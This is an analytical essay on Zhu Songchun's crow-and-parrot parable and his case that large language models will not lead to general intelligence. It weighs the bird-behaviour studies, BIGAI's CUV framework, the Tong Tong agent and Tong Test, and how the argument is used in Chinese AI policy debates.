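# Zhu Songchun's crow and parrot: an argument that large language models will not reach general intelligence

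## What the parable says and what it can prove

Since 2017, the Chinese computer scientist Zhu Songchun has used a comparison between a crow and a parrot to argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). A parrot repeats what it has heard many times, while the crow in Zhu's story works out for itself how to open a nut too hard for its beak. Zhu holds that most modern AI resembles the parrot, that more data will not turn it into a crow, and that researchers who want general intelligence should take the crow as their model.

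Zhu, born in 1968 in Hubei province, earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and spent 18 years at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). His field was computer vision, the attempt to make machines interpret images. In 2004 he co-founded an institute in his home town to build large image datasets. By 2010 he had shut it down because, according to *‘I have to do it’* (Thao and Ngo, 2025), he was convinced that such datasets and machine learning alone could not create true intelligence. He moved back to China in August 2020. Beijing's city government agreed to fund the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which he directs. The lecture slides *小时浅谈人工智能* (2022) describe its goal as a general agent that perceives, decides, learns, acts and cooperates on its own, in keeping with human emotions and ethics.

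Most of the systems in this dispute are neural networks, which are programs that contain many adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by feeding it examples and adjusting the numbers to bring its output closer to what they want. In supervised learning, people supply the right answers in advance, for instance by labelling a million photographs. A network that sorts its inputs into categories is a classifier. A large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and usually trained further afterwards. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system able to do most or all of what human minds can do. People now use Zhu's birds to argue about whether large language models can lead to AGI, though he did not invent them for that purpose.

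### The crow at the crossing

Zhu told the story in 2017 in a long Chinese essay that grew out of his lectures. An English version, Zhu's *AI*, followed while he was still at UCLA. Both versions begin with the parrot. A parrot that hears a short sentence often enough will repeat it, much as the chatbots of the time did. Zhu wrote that both can talk, but neither can connect its words to objects, people and events in the world, or to cause and effect.

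A wild, untrained crow in a Japanese city finds a nut but cannot break the shell. An ape would fetch stones, but the crow carries the nut into the air and drops it several times, without success. Then it discovers that it can put the nut on the road for a passing car to crush. The food is now in the middle of traffic, where the crow could be killed if it stops to eat. At this point Zhu remarks that the crow has had no dataset and no supervised learning, and that it cannot rehearse until it gets it right, because it has only one life.

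The crow begins to watch a junction where cars and people sometimes stop. It has to work out how the traffic lights, the pedestrian light, the crossing and the stopping of the cars are connected, including which light controls which direction. It then picks a wire directly above a crossing. If it did its watching somewhere else, it must assume that the same causal relations hold at the new spot. Zhu thought the machine learning of 2017 was especially weak at applying what it had learned to a new situation. A robot that had learned to grasp a toy block could fail once somebody moved the block, and a game-playing program had to learn again when the picture on the screen changed. The crow drops its nut on the crossing, lets a car drive over it, waits for the pedestrian light, and walks out in front of the stopped cars to eat.

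Zhu took three lessons from this. The crow is fully autonomous, in that a single animal perceives, reasons, learns and acts. It manages with little data, without millions of labelled examples or a teacher. And it runs on very little power, 0.1 to 0.2 watts by his figures, against 10 to 25 watts for a human brain. He also put the crow's brain at less than 1% of the size of a human one, so its lower power use is roughly what its size would predict. He cared more about the comparison with robots. A colleague had joked that a robot working as people do for any length of time would need two miniature nuclear power plants, one to run its motors and computers and one to cool them.

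From then on Zhu called the two kinds of intelligence "crow mode" and "parrot mode", and he wanted science to pursue crow mode. He conceded that parrot mode could work commercially in particular applications. In the English version, he added that nobody should discard it and that such a simple analogy does not clear up every question about intelligence.

### Big data, small task

Zhu paired the birds with two slogans. One of them, "big data, small task", was his name for the standard procedure of deep learning in the 2010s. An engineer chooses one job, such as recognising faces, writes a simple loss function (a score of how wrong the answers are), and fits a model to a mass of examples until the score improves. Zhu granted that this worked well on some problems, but complained that the finished model could not carry its skill over to another job or explain its answers. If you plant melons,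 he asked, how can you hope to harvest beans? *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) defines the paradigm in the same way, as using massive data to train "a classifier for a single narrow task". The article's first author was his former student Yixin Zhu, and Zhu Songchun was the last.

"Small data, big task" reverses this. Many tasks, rather than large amounts of data, are meant to shape the system, as the need to eat, stay safe and reproduce shapes an animal. One system should then solve many problems from few examples, because it has acquired common sense about what things are for, how they behave physically, and what people intend. An experiment that Zhu's laboratory published in 2015 illustrates the idea. A program received one example of a person shovelling earth. From a set of tools, it picked the shovel first and a brush second. When the researchers replaced the tools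 with household objects, it picked a pan first and a cup second. It also worked out where to hold each object and which part should touch the earth. Training a classifier on photographs of shovels gives it no basis for ranking a pan above a brush.

The systems Zhu criticised in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released, each did one job. He objected that image classifiers label a room "kitchen" from its visual features, when a room is a kitchen because of what a person can do there. He also criticised visual question answering, in which developers train a network on pictures paired with text so that it can answer questions about a picture. He called these typical parrot systems and wrote that their answers often missed what the picture contained. He objected to chatbots too, and described their conversation with a word from his native Hubei for idle, rambling talk.

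Zhu now applies the phrase "big data, small task" to models like ChatGPT, and Thao and Ngo quote him as comparing the difference between AGI and present AI based on language models to that between a crow and a parrot. "Big data" describes these models even better than it described earlier systems, but "small task" has become ambiguous. A language model is initially trained for one narrow objective, predicting text. Yet the same model translates, summarises, writes programs and answers examination questions, and it can often do a task that nobody specified in training when given an instruction or a few examples.

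In the English version of the essay, Zhu flatly predicted that a "parrot" model could not perform any task other than the one its makers trained it for. That was nearly true of face recognisers. It is false of large language models if "task" means the jobs users give them. If "task" means the training objective, the "parrot" label still applies, but the conclusion no longer follows, because training on a small task has given these models a wide range of abilities. Zhu can still argue, as he later does, that all this work with text falls short of what a crow does in a street, but that is a different objection from the one he made with the slogan in 2017, and it needs its own support.

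Zhu's parrot predates the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021, more than three years after his essay. They applied the phrase to large language models from the start, and much of their paper concerns the costs and harms of such models. Like Zhu, they complained about words without meaning, but they had no counterpart to his crow and did not propose another route to general intelligence.

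### What crows and parrots do

Zhu credits the pictures of his crow to a study from Sendai, a city in northern Japan, titled *When and where did crows learn to use automobiles as nutcrackers?* (Nihei and Higuchi, 2001). Nihei and Higuchi sent out 679 questionnaires, mostly to university staff and students, birdwatchers and driving instructors. Of the 505 people who replied, 112 had seen crows use cars to crack walnuts. About nine in ten of them had seen a crow place a nut where wheels were likely to pass, and nearly half had seen one put a nut in front of a stopped car. The earliest sightings came from a driving school in 1975, and over some twenty years the habit spread to places within about five kilometres.

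The behaviour is real, but its history is less heroic than the parable suggests. Instructors told Nihei and Higuchi that crows had been dropping walnuts on the school's smooth, wide roads since the 1960s. The researchers think it likely that the birds happened to see cars crush nuts they had dropped, and then learned to put nuts where cars would run over them. Light traffic helped by giving them time to eat.

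An earlier, more detailed study offers evidence about how much the birds understood. In *Variations of behaviour of Carrion Crows Corvus corone using automobiles as nutcrackers*, Nihei (1995) recorded 43 cases over 21 months. Some crows moved a nut back into the path of the wheels after a car had knocked it aside. One walked in front of a car that was just pulling away, forced it to stop, and set down its nut. Others waited on a wire for as long as 35 minutes. Nihei concluded that the behaviour was intentional. In two cases, however, a crow kept waiting after its nut had rolled to a place where no car would go. He took this for probable imitation by birds that had copied the act without understanding its purpose. He thought other crows had learned the whole technique by watching a successful one. If he is right, "nobody taught it" is true of the first inventors but perhaps of few later crows,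 and some crows also behave in parrot mode.

The end of Zhu's story, with the pedestrian light and the safe meal, does not come from Nihei and Higuchi. In their survey, crows placed nuts while cars were stopped at a red light. The crows did not eat safely either, as some kept eating in front of cars whose drivers honked, and some had to jump clear when a driver accelerated. The version with the crossing is familiar from television. In the BBC's *Wild crows inhabiting the city use it to their advantage*, David Attenborough describes crows that wait beside pedestrian crossings until the lights stop the traffic, then collect the cracked nut. The clip shows some crows eating at crossings, but it cannot show that they understood how the lights work, because a crow that simply came down whenever the cars stopped would look the same. Yet Zhu rests most of his claims about causal reasoning and its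 transfer from one place to another on this scene.

In America, the idea that crows use cars to crack nuts went back to Maple's 1974 note, *Do Crows Use Automobiles as Nutcrackers?*, about one crow that dropped a walnut on a street in Davis, California. The nut still appeared intact after several cars had passed. More than twenty years later, Cristol, Switzer and colleagues (1997) tested the idea in Davis and reported the study in *Crows Do Not Use Automobiles as Nutcrackers*. They watched crows with walnuts on the road during 200 short periods when a car was approaching, and matched each with a period when no car was coming, of the same length, on the same stretch of road and with the same number of crows. If the crows meant to use the cars, they should have brought or dropped more nuts when a car was approaching, and left more nuts behind when they flew off.

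The crows did not bring, drop or abandon nuts more often when a car was coming. They arrived with a nut 13 times when a car was coming and 13 times when none was, and they dropped nuts 16 times with a car coming and 19 times without. Of the birds that left the road, 13.6% left their nut behind when a car was approaching, compared with 18.5% when there was no car. No car hit a walnut in any of the 200 periods. Cristol and colleagues concluded that the crows were using the hard road surface and that the cars were incidental, though they said they could not rule out that crows use cars deliberately elsewhere.

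The result is sound for Davis but does not carry over well to Sendai. The birds in Davis were American crows, while those in Japan were carrion crows. The method would also have missed much of what Nihei saw. An observation period in Davis began only when a crow was standing on the road with its nut as a car approached, and lasted between five and ten seconds on average. A crow that left its nut on an empty road and then sat on a wire for half an hour would not have been counted.

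Later work from Japan favours Nihei. In the city of Hakodate, Mikami (2018) found crows using cars more often at intersections than on straight roads, but dropping nuts from the air equally often at both. Suzuki, Saito and Mikami (2022), in *Seasonal differences in the toughness of walnut shells revealed by dropping experiments*, showed that walnuts break more easily in December than in October, and Sato, Yagihashi and Mikami (2024), in *As the season progresses, Carrion Crows Corvus corone rely less on automobiles*, observed crows switching from cars to dropping over the same months. Accidental use of cars would not produce that pattern. The question has also partly reopened in California, where Glassman and Banno (2024), in *American Crow Cracks Open Bivalve via Automobile*, describe a crow that walked onto a road, set down what was probably a mussel, and waited on a fencepost until a car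 crushed it. Their account covers one bird on one morning, and they grant that the bird may have been lucky.

A crow can use cars purposefully without Zhu's chain of causal inference. It could learn the method by trial and error, with some copying, and never represent why it works. *Tool-related Cognition* (2007), a paper on New Caledonian crows, which make their own tools, argues more generally that tool-oriented behaviour does not necessarily go with unusual cognition, though it offers good material for experiments that test for such cognition.

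Parrots do much more than repeat. In 2012 Alice Auersperg and colleagues described a captive cockatoo named Figaro that bit splinters from a wooden beam and used them to rake in nuts from outside its aviary. Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor reported in 2020 that kea, the mountain parrots of New Zealand, preferred a token drawn from the jar with the higher proportion of rewarding ones. Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot Alex answered questions in English about the colour, shape and material of objects in front of him, showing the link between word and thing that Zhu says parrots lack. These findings don't damage his argument about machines, in which "parrot" is only a label for imitation, but they do show that the same animal can mimic and reason, so a gift for mimicry is no evidence that reasoning is absent.

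### What follows from one crow

Zhu argues that the world's best scientists have not solved the problem of general cognition, but "the crow proves that a solution exists". This holds as an existence proof, and most of the corrections to the story do not undermine it. Even if the Sendai crows found their trick by luck and passed it on by example, they learned it without millions of labelled pictures and on a fraction of a watt, leaving out what evolution had built in. The crows are therefore evidence against the claim that flexible behaviour in a messy street is impossible without enormous datasets.

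The crow proves only that a crow's abilities are possible with little data. It does not speak, do arithmetic or plan a building, so its example does not prove that the whole range of human abilities is possible with little data. It also does not show engineers how to reproduce the crow's abilities. Zhu admitted this in 2017, when he told his audience that the solution exists but that we do not know how to realise it by scientific means.

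An existence proof shows that one route works, but it does not rule out others. Birds proved that flight was possible, and aeroplanes later flew without flapping their wings. To show that large language models will not reach AGI, Zhu needs the further premise that AGI requires something which training on text leaves out, and which neither more of that training nor any later addition to it can supply. Observations of crows, however good, cannot establish this premise, because it is about the models.

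## Zhu's case against large language models and BIGAI's alternative

In a July 2026 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Zhu called large language models essentially tools for matching statistical patterns. He argued that they work with the probabilities of word sequences and have no real understanding, reasoning or grasp of cause and effect.

Zhu was more generous in an interview with Tencent's technology news service during the conference, accepting that the models had improved at generating language, holding conversations and using tools, and were useful for writing and programming. He objected to people taking such gains as a sign that AGI is near.

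The main step in Zhu's argument concerns architecture, the way a mind or machine is organised. Different animals have different cognitive architectures, and no amount of data or training takes an animal beyond the limits of its own. Zhu thinks the same holds for language models. He says they lack a stable model of the world, a mechanism for handling causes, a system of goals and a structure of values, so he expects them to reach a limit however much text they are trained on. For the same reason, he rejects the inference to general intelligence from scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably with more data, parameters (the adjustable numbers) and computing power. He compares it to expecting general ability from a student who gets stacks of exam papers in advance but never learns to think.

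In early 2024, Zhu compared the gap between large models and AGI to the gap between climbing Everest and reaching the moon. A climber gets higher with every step, but going beyond the summit takes a different kind of vehicle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made much the same joke about AI in 1965, about a man climbing a tree to reach the moon.

Zhu is right that architecture limits what a system can learn, but his comparison with Everest assumes that the limit for language models lies below AGI, which is the point in dispute. Known mathematical results do not put the limit especially low. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, provided it may write out enough intermediate steps. Their proof shows that the right settings for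 the network exist, but training may never find them. Language models may therefore still have the limit Zhu describes, but he needs evidence for it from what the models do.

### The brain in a vat

In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) looked for such evidence in the models of the time. The title comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a supercomputer feeds a convincing illusion to the nerves of a brain in a vat. Putnam argued that someone who lived like this could not mean what we mean by "brain" or "vat", because nothing would connect the words with real brains and vats. Ma and colleagues considered language models to be in the same position, because they learn how words go with other words but have no contact with the things the words stand for.

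Ma and colleagues illustrated this by letting two sessions of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, talk to each other. The conversation began with "It is hot today", and within a few messages the sessions were repeatedly thanking each other. The researchers saw this as symbols leading only to other symbols, with no connection to the world. This is weak evidence because it comes from one short conversation, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be polite.

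Their other examples are more substantial. GPT-4 found the right answer to a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, but its proof was wrong. In one experiment, researchers took logic puzzles about bears, dogs and cows and replaced the names with arbitrary codes such as "e4", leaving the logic intact. Ma and colleagues wrote that performance fell nearly to the level of guessing. The figures they reprint support this for ChatGPT, which scored 53% on deduction, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 fell from 79% to 69%, still well above chance.

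The example closest to the crow is an experiment in developmental psychology. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel gave children a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. Children who try different combinations soon discover which objects are blickets. A group that included Zhu built a computer version in 2022, and language models did no better at it than choosing at random. Ma and colleagues concluded that the models had stored what people already knew about causes but could not discover anything new by acting.

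All these failures come from models of 2022 and 2023. The flawed proof is the most clearly outdated example, since models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the same Olympiad in 2025. A failure in one generation of models does not prove that later generations will have the same limit.

The philosophical half of the argument does not become outdated in this way, but philosophers dispute it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have pointed out that the people who wrote a model's training text were in contact with real things. On theories like Putnam's, a speaker can refer to Aristotle through a chain of other speakers without ever having met him, and a model's words might refer in the same way. Even if a model's words lack meaning, it does not follow that the model cannot do the task. The blicket experiment was meant to show that it cannot, which the thought experiment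 alone does not do.

### What Zhu means by AGI

The translator of *Song-Chun Zhu*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Zhu's Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general purpose AI" and prefers that translation. Zhu's definition is stricter than either English phrase suggests. In the Tencent interview he said such a system must have physical common sense and understand society. It must also handle an unlimited range of tasks, set tasks for itself, and act from its own values, so that it knows why it is doing something and what it should not do. Those values must agree with human ones.

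The 2023 paper explains why Zhu demands an unlimited range of tasks. If a system is said to become general once it can do N tasks, why should one more task make the difference when it was not general at N − 1? Ma and colleagues therefore reject any checklist, though they do not expect a general agent to be omnipotent. They are right that every threshold is arbitrary, but many useful distinctions have arbitrary thresholds, and no finite test can confirm an unlimited range. An examiner can only sample unfamiliar tasks and generalise from the results.

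Zhu would not count a system as AGI if it did any job a person gave it but never set itself a goal, though most people who use the term would. His disagreement with the builders of language models is therefore partly about the definition of AGI, and no improvement in their models' performance could prove him wrong on that part. He also makes a testable claim that abilities will not generalise reliably in open environments without a world model, causal mechanisms, goals and values.

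Many researchers worry about machines with goals of their own. When Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked in 2023 how people would keep such agents in check, Zhu proposed starting them in a "cage" and widening their abilities and values step by step as they proved safe. He argued that an explicit architecture would help, because people can better control a system they understand. That advantage depends on people still being able to understand the architecture as the agent learns.

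### The five hidden domains

Zhu's alternative grew out of computer vision. In *Dark, Beyond Deep*, Zhu and colleagues argued that much of what a person understands in a picture is not in its pixels. In one kitchen scene, we expect water to come out of the kettle, and we guess that somebody turned the ketchup bottle upside down so that gravity would draw the ketchup towards the opening. We infer a glass table under the dog, which would otherwise be floating in mid-air. The article calls such things "dark", by analogy with the dark matter that astronomers infer from its effects. Some things are darker than others. A face is easy to recognise from its appearance, a chair is harder because chairs vary so much, and the liquid inside a kettle is not visible at all.

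The paper groups this knowledge into five domains. Causality concerns which events change which states, and physics applies causality to how objects move and support each other. Functionality is what somebody could do with an object. Intent is what another person or animal is trying to do. Utility is what an agent prefers, and so which action it will choose. A vision system should infer whatever knowledge from these domains its current task requires. A robot needs different facts about a mug to grip its body than to hook a finger through its handle, so no single label is enough for both tasks.

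Zhu's group stores such knowledge in and-or graphs. An and-node breaks something into its parts, and an or-node lists alternatives. "Striking with a tool", for example, might break down into a grip, a swing and a point of contact, with several alternatives for the grip. Choosing one branch at every or-node produces a parse graph, which is an interpretation of a particular scene or action. A small graph can yield many parse graphs, including combinations that never occurred in training.

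Zhu and David Mumford, his doctoral supervisor, set out the mathematics in *A Stochastic Grammar of Images* (2006). A parse graph *pg* has the probability

p(*pg*) = exp(−E(*pg*)) / Z

where E adds up the costs of the choices at the or-nodes, the attributes of the parts and the relations between them, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Given an image I, the program searches for the parse graph that maximises p(I | *pg*) × p(*pg*). It looks, in other words, for an interpretation that is plausible in itself and also accounts for the image.

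### Cracking a nut without a hammer

Yixin Zhu, Yibiao Zhao and Zhu Songchun applied this approach to the crow's problem of cracking nuts in *Understanding Tools*, the 2015 paper whose program also found substitutes for a shovel. The program was given one video, from a camera that also records depth, of a person choosing a hammer from several tools and cracking a nut with it. It was based on the assumption that the person had chosen sensibly, so the hammer, held and swung that way, must be better than the tools left on the table.

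For each possible use of each tool, the program calculated a list φ of physical quantities, such as force and pressure. It then looked for weights w that gave the person's choice a higher total, w · φ, than any alternative. From this comparison it learned that force is what matters in cracking a nut.

The researchers then gave it a table of unfamiliar objects, none of them a hammer. For every object, the program worked out where a hand could grip it, which part would hit the nut and how the arm would move. It calculated the physical effect and ranked the results. In the paper's opening example, it picked a wooden leg.

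This is the most persuasive example of "small data, big task", but the program relied on much more than the single video. The researchers had already chosen which physical quantities it could consider and how it would represent an object, a grip and a movement. It used the video only to work out which of these quantities mattered. A crow also starts with a lot of built-in knowledge from evolution, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Still, the program could not have discovered a quantity that was missing from its list, or come up with the idea of using a passing car. To extend the method to everyday life, somebody has to write down the rest of common sense or find a way for the system to learn it. Ma and colleagues conceded in 2023 that how to formulate existing knowledge and use it to discover more was still an open problem.

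### CUV and Tong Tong

In the CUV framework, Zhu tries to describe a whole agent instead of a single skill. C is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and makes decisions. U is a set of "potential functions", which represent the agent's ability to understand and act in its surroundings. V is a hierarchy of value functions, which supply its motives. An agent is a point (C, U, V) in a space of possible agents, and its learning can be described as a path through that space.

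That account comes from "AI gets a mind of its own", a feature in *Science* on 28 March 2025 that explains CUV without equations. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* reproduces it in Chinese and English and presents it as the journal's reporting. However, the Chinese text ends by stating that BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, both headed by Zhu, supported the article. The English text below it omits this statement. The stated support suggests that the feature was sponsored content, and the feature is not evidence that the journal's editors or reviewers had assessed the work.

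CUV notation can describe almost anything. A chess program has an architecture, some abilities and a function that scores positions. A language model trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a system according to how well its actions turn out, also fits, though Zhu would object that its goals come from outside. The framework becomes a theory of general intelligence only when somebody specifies which C, U and V produce it.

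BIGAI's candidate is Tong Tong, a simulated girl whose name comes from the Chinese word for "general". She looks three or four years old in the *Science* feature. At her first showing, in Beijing in January 2024, she straightened a crooked picture and wiped up spilled milk without instructions. In terms of CUV, she values a tidy room more than an untidy one, her abilities include seeing and reaching, and her architecture uses the difference in value to plan what to do. In March 2026 BIGAI presented version 3.0, with improvements in spatial, cognitive and social intelligence, along with Tongnao ("Tong brain"), a system meant to connect such agents to physical robots.

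Tencent's interviewer reports that, by the team's own measure, some of Tong Tong's cognitive and behavioural abilities have reached the level of a child of five or six. This does not mean that Tong Tong matches a child of that age overall.

### Who marks the test

BIGAI also designed its own test of general intelligence, the Tong Test, which Yujia Peng and colleagues, including Zhu, proposed in the journal *Engineering* in 2023. It places an agent in a simulated world that can generate endless new tasks, and scores both abilities and values on five levels. The *Science* feature gives the example of a baby crying on the floor. The agent's response could reveal whether it understands the situation, what it infers about the baby, and whether it cares. This suits Zhu's definition better than an exam paper does, and testing values as well as skills is sensible. But the people who built the agent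 also chose the abilities, the levels and the simulated world, so a high score is hard to interpret.

The most impressive claim for Tong Tong is also the hardest to check. 肖 (2026) reports in *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”*, an article for the news site Guangming Online, that Tong Tong came first in the world overall in an "authoritative" evaluation and beat GPT-5 and other leading foreign models on six subtasks. The article doesn't identify the evaluation or the organisation that ran it, or give the total number of subtasks. GPT-5 was also almost a year old by then.

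In 2023 Zhu and his co-authors complained that OpenAI's secrecy made its results hard to interpret. They asked for transparent evaluation on tasks that rarely appear on the internet, so that a system must learn from interaction instead of retrieving an answer. They were also wary of claims that language models understand other minds. In one example, Natalie puts a ring in box A and then watches Michal move it to box B. ChatGPT still answered that Natalie would look in box A, as if it had matched the story to a familiar psychological test and missed the change. By the same standard, showing that Tong Tong has a child's understanding would require outsiders to alter her tasks in ways her builders had not foreseen.

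The same applies to Zhu's claims about language models. Tencent's interviewer summarises his view as being that social intelligence is the last barrier to AGI and that every current large model fails at it completely. His own 2023 paper was more careful. It cited research suggesting that models at the time had some ability to track what other people believe, but that this ability was fragile and relied on shortcuts.

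BIGAI has made part of its testing environment public. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Zhu co-authored, describes an open-source simulator with 115 indoor scenes and a town with simulated traffic, similar to the setting of Zhu's crow example. Its benchmarks include navigating a room, doing household chores, cooperating with people and playing games between several agents. Other researchers can connect their own models and compare them on the same tasks. This partly meets the demand for openness, but releasing the simulator does not by itself provide a public test of Tong Tong.

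### BIGAI's own language models

BIGAI's researchers also rely on the technology that Zhu criticises. In the TongSIM simulator, a mixture of fixed rules and language models controls the background characters. *An Embodied Generalist Agent in 3D World* (2023), by Jiangyong Huang and colleagues, again including Zhu, presents LEO, an agent that answers questions about a room, finds its way around and handles objects. LEO is built on Vicuna-7B, an openly available language model that the team trained further. The team also used language models to help produce the training data.

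Zhu's commercial plans are consistent with this. In April 2026 he started a chip company whose investors include BIGAI. 钛媒体's *通芯智能已完成数亿元融资，首款AGI芯片计划12月开展原型验证*, a news item from November, reports that the company's first product will run large models as well as world models and general agents, and that prototype checks are due in early December.

None of this contradicts Zhu's position, since he accepts language models as tools and denies only that they lead to AGI by themselves. But it makes his alternative harder to judge. If an agent like LEO does well, the reason might be its body, its training in three dimensions or its language model. Researchers can separate these effects by removing or replacing one part at a time and measuring how the agent's performance changes. The most informative test of Zhu's alternative would compare two agents with the same language model, simulated body and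 experience, only one of which has BIGAI's causal and value systems.

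## How the parable is used and disputed in China

Zhu makes his case to officials and investors as well as to scientists. If language models cannot lead to AGI, a country that copies the American laboratories is spending its money badly, and researchers with another plan deserve some of that money. In his public speeches, Zhu now presents the contrast between parrot and crow as a choice between national strategies, with "small data, big task" as the Chinese one.

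### From Peking University to Shanghai

On 11 January 2025, Zhu spoke at the Guanghua New Year Forum at Peking University, where he is dean of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He also sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the state. In an interview with the state-run outlet Economic View, translated by CSET, he described the race to AGI as a struggle for "control of the narrative". He said Americans had convinced the world that data, computing power and chips were barriers no other country could overcome. According to Zhu, companies elsewhere then lost confidence and invested timidly while capital flowed to the United States, which widened the technological gap.

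His example of the damage was the "Battle of the Hundred Models" of 2023, when Chinese companies rushed out competing language models. Zhu thought most of this was imitation and a waste of resources. He wanted China to back "small data, big task" research, organise scientists into new kinds of teams, and change how it evaluates and rewards them. He compared the right strategy to the game of Go, in which a player has to watch the whole board instead of trying to win every local fight.

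Nine days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 in reasoning and cost far less to use. This supported Zhu's claim that the American barriers were lower than they looked. But R1 is a large language model, so its success did not support his other claim, that such models are the wrong route to general intelligence.

Zhu returned to the subject on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. In the published text, *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026) ("Zhu Songchun's 20,000-character speech"), he says Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington together use the promise of AGI to draw the world's capital into American data centres, power grids and chip factories. He thinks the US government tolerates an AI bubble because the buildings and the talent will stay in America after it bursts, as the fibre-optic cables did after the dot-com crash. He also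 says that in June 2026 Washington had Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models, and he argues that this shows why China needs its own hardware and software.

He then attacked three beliefs that he said companies had turned into sales pitches. Two of them were that large models are AGI, or nearly so, and that scale is enough to reach it. He repeated his earlier technical objections, but also complained that the organisers of important Chinese conferences had built their programmes around the scaling story and invited American experts to repeat it.

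The third belief is that AI may wipe out humanity. Zhu considers much of this talk marketing, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. He accused Anthropic of withholding its Mythos 5 model on safety grounds to make it seem scarce, and then preparing to sell shares, though he added that safety and regulation matter. But a commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, and many people who give this one don't run AI companies. In May 2023, Zeng Yi and Zhang Yaqin, two Chinese scientists who share some of Zhu's doubts about language models, signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

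### Share prices as evidence

In the July 2026 speech, Zhu recalled that in January 2025 he had questioned the approach of big data, big computing power and big models. He said the violent swings in global technology shares now confirmed his judgement.

Those shares had risen steeply before he first raised his doubts. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index dominated by technology companies, closed at about 10,466 at the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. On 10 January 2025, the day before Zhu spoke at Peking University, it closed at about 19,160, some 83% higher. Zhu attributes the rising prices to the AGI story but treats the later swings as evidence about the technology, and anyone who uses share prices as evidence about language models has to explain the rises as well as the falls.

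Share prices are poor evidence about whether a language model can understand cause and effect, because they reflect what investors expect companies to earn. Investors may sell because interest rates rise or because a company has borrowed too much.

In 2017, Zhu granted that parrot mode could succeed commercially without being general intelligence. By the same reasoning, large losses cannot prove that a system lacks general intelligence. The market falls lend some support to his narrower claim that investors had paid too much for the AGI story. But his own theory of the bubble complicates even that claim, because he expects America to come out of a crash with a lasting advantage.

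### Beijing backs both routes

When Zhu called for independence, the government was already supporting more than one approach to general AI. On 30 May 2023, Beijing's city government issued a plan for general AI. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a study for CSET, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) point to a section of the plan with five items. Four cover algorithms, training data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware for large models. The fifth calls for "exploring new paths", including robots that learn in open environments and systems modelled on the brain.

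Other authorities followed. In March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that China must explore several routes to general AI. A month later the Beijing district of Haidian, home to more than 90 companies developing large models, issued a three-year plan for embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in its surroundings, usually through a robot. These plans give Zhu's programme a place in the budget, but they do not show that officials agree with him about language models, since a government that does not know which route will work can sensibly support several.

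Hannas and colleagues suspect the state has another reason to like Zhu's approach. Large models are hard to censor because nobody fully understands how they work internally, whereas the Communist Party's values could be built into an agent with an explicit value system. The researchers infer this largely from Zhu's statements about values and trust.

They also looked for doubts about language models in Chinese research, searching for papers published since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that dealt with both general AI and language models. They found 35 in CSET's database and another 43 on the wider web. The lead analyst discarded 15 as off topic. One expert read the remaining 63 and chose 24 as examples of work on problems that keep large models from becoming general.

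A selection like this can show that such research exists, but not how common it is. The researchers did not count the Chinese papers that are optimistic about language models, or run the same search on American ones. Zhu is an author of six of the 24 papers, so they are not all independent of one another. Several others are ordinary attempts to improve language models, such as a method for adapting them more efficiently, and researchers can do that work without thinking the models are a dead end. The study supports its modest conclusion that an influential part of China's AI community doubts that language models will reach general intelligence by themselves. Its suggestion that China's broader approach may give the country an advantage in the race is much more speculative.

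Hannas and colleagues also apply Zhu's slogan "big data, small task" to language models, which they contrast with older single-purpose systems. Zhu, however, first aimed the slogan at those older systems.

### Doubters who build large models

The scientists CSET quotes agree that today's language models are not enough, but they disagree about what to do next. Shen Xiangyang (Harry Shum), a former Microsoft executive who chairs the academic committee of Zhu's institute at Peking University, is close to Zhu. He endorses the view, which he credits to the American critic Gary Marcus, that the technical approach behind ChatGPT will never produce real intelligence.

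Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is building an AI system from spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons communicate through timed pulses, roughly as nerve cells do. His team believes that AI will be truly meaningful and beneficial "only by mirroring the structure of the human brain" and the mechanisms of both the brain and evolution. That view would count against language models and also against Zhu's and-or graphs, which do not copy the brain's structure.

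Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, founded Zhipu, one of China's leading developers of language models. He thinks the scaling law "still has a long way to go", but sees no guarantee that scaling will lead to general intelligence. He wants models to be "embodied in the world", and expects brain research to provide ideas but not a blueprint.

Huang Tiejun, vice dean of the institute that Zhu heads, holds a similar position. He founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is separate from Zhu's BIGAI. Huang calls language models "static emergence based on big data" and contrasts them with embodied systems, which gain new abilities by interacting with their environment. He expects scaling laws to keep working but wants to combine large models with embodiment and brain-inspired AI. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, complains that language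 models cannot "truly understand the physical world". He proposes joining them to explicit models of physics and to knowledge graphs, which are networks of stated facts.

Tang, Huang and Zhang see a language model as an incomplete machine that engineers can extend. Zhu also accepts language models as tools, but he would put them inside an architecture that starts from causes and values. The quotations do not establish which plan would work, but they show that a Chinese scientist can share most of Zhu's complaints and still build language models professionally.

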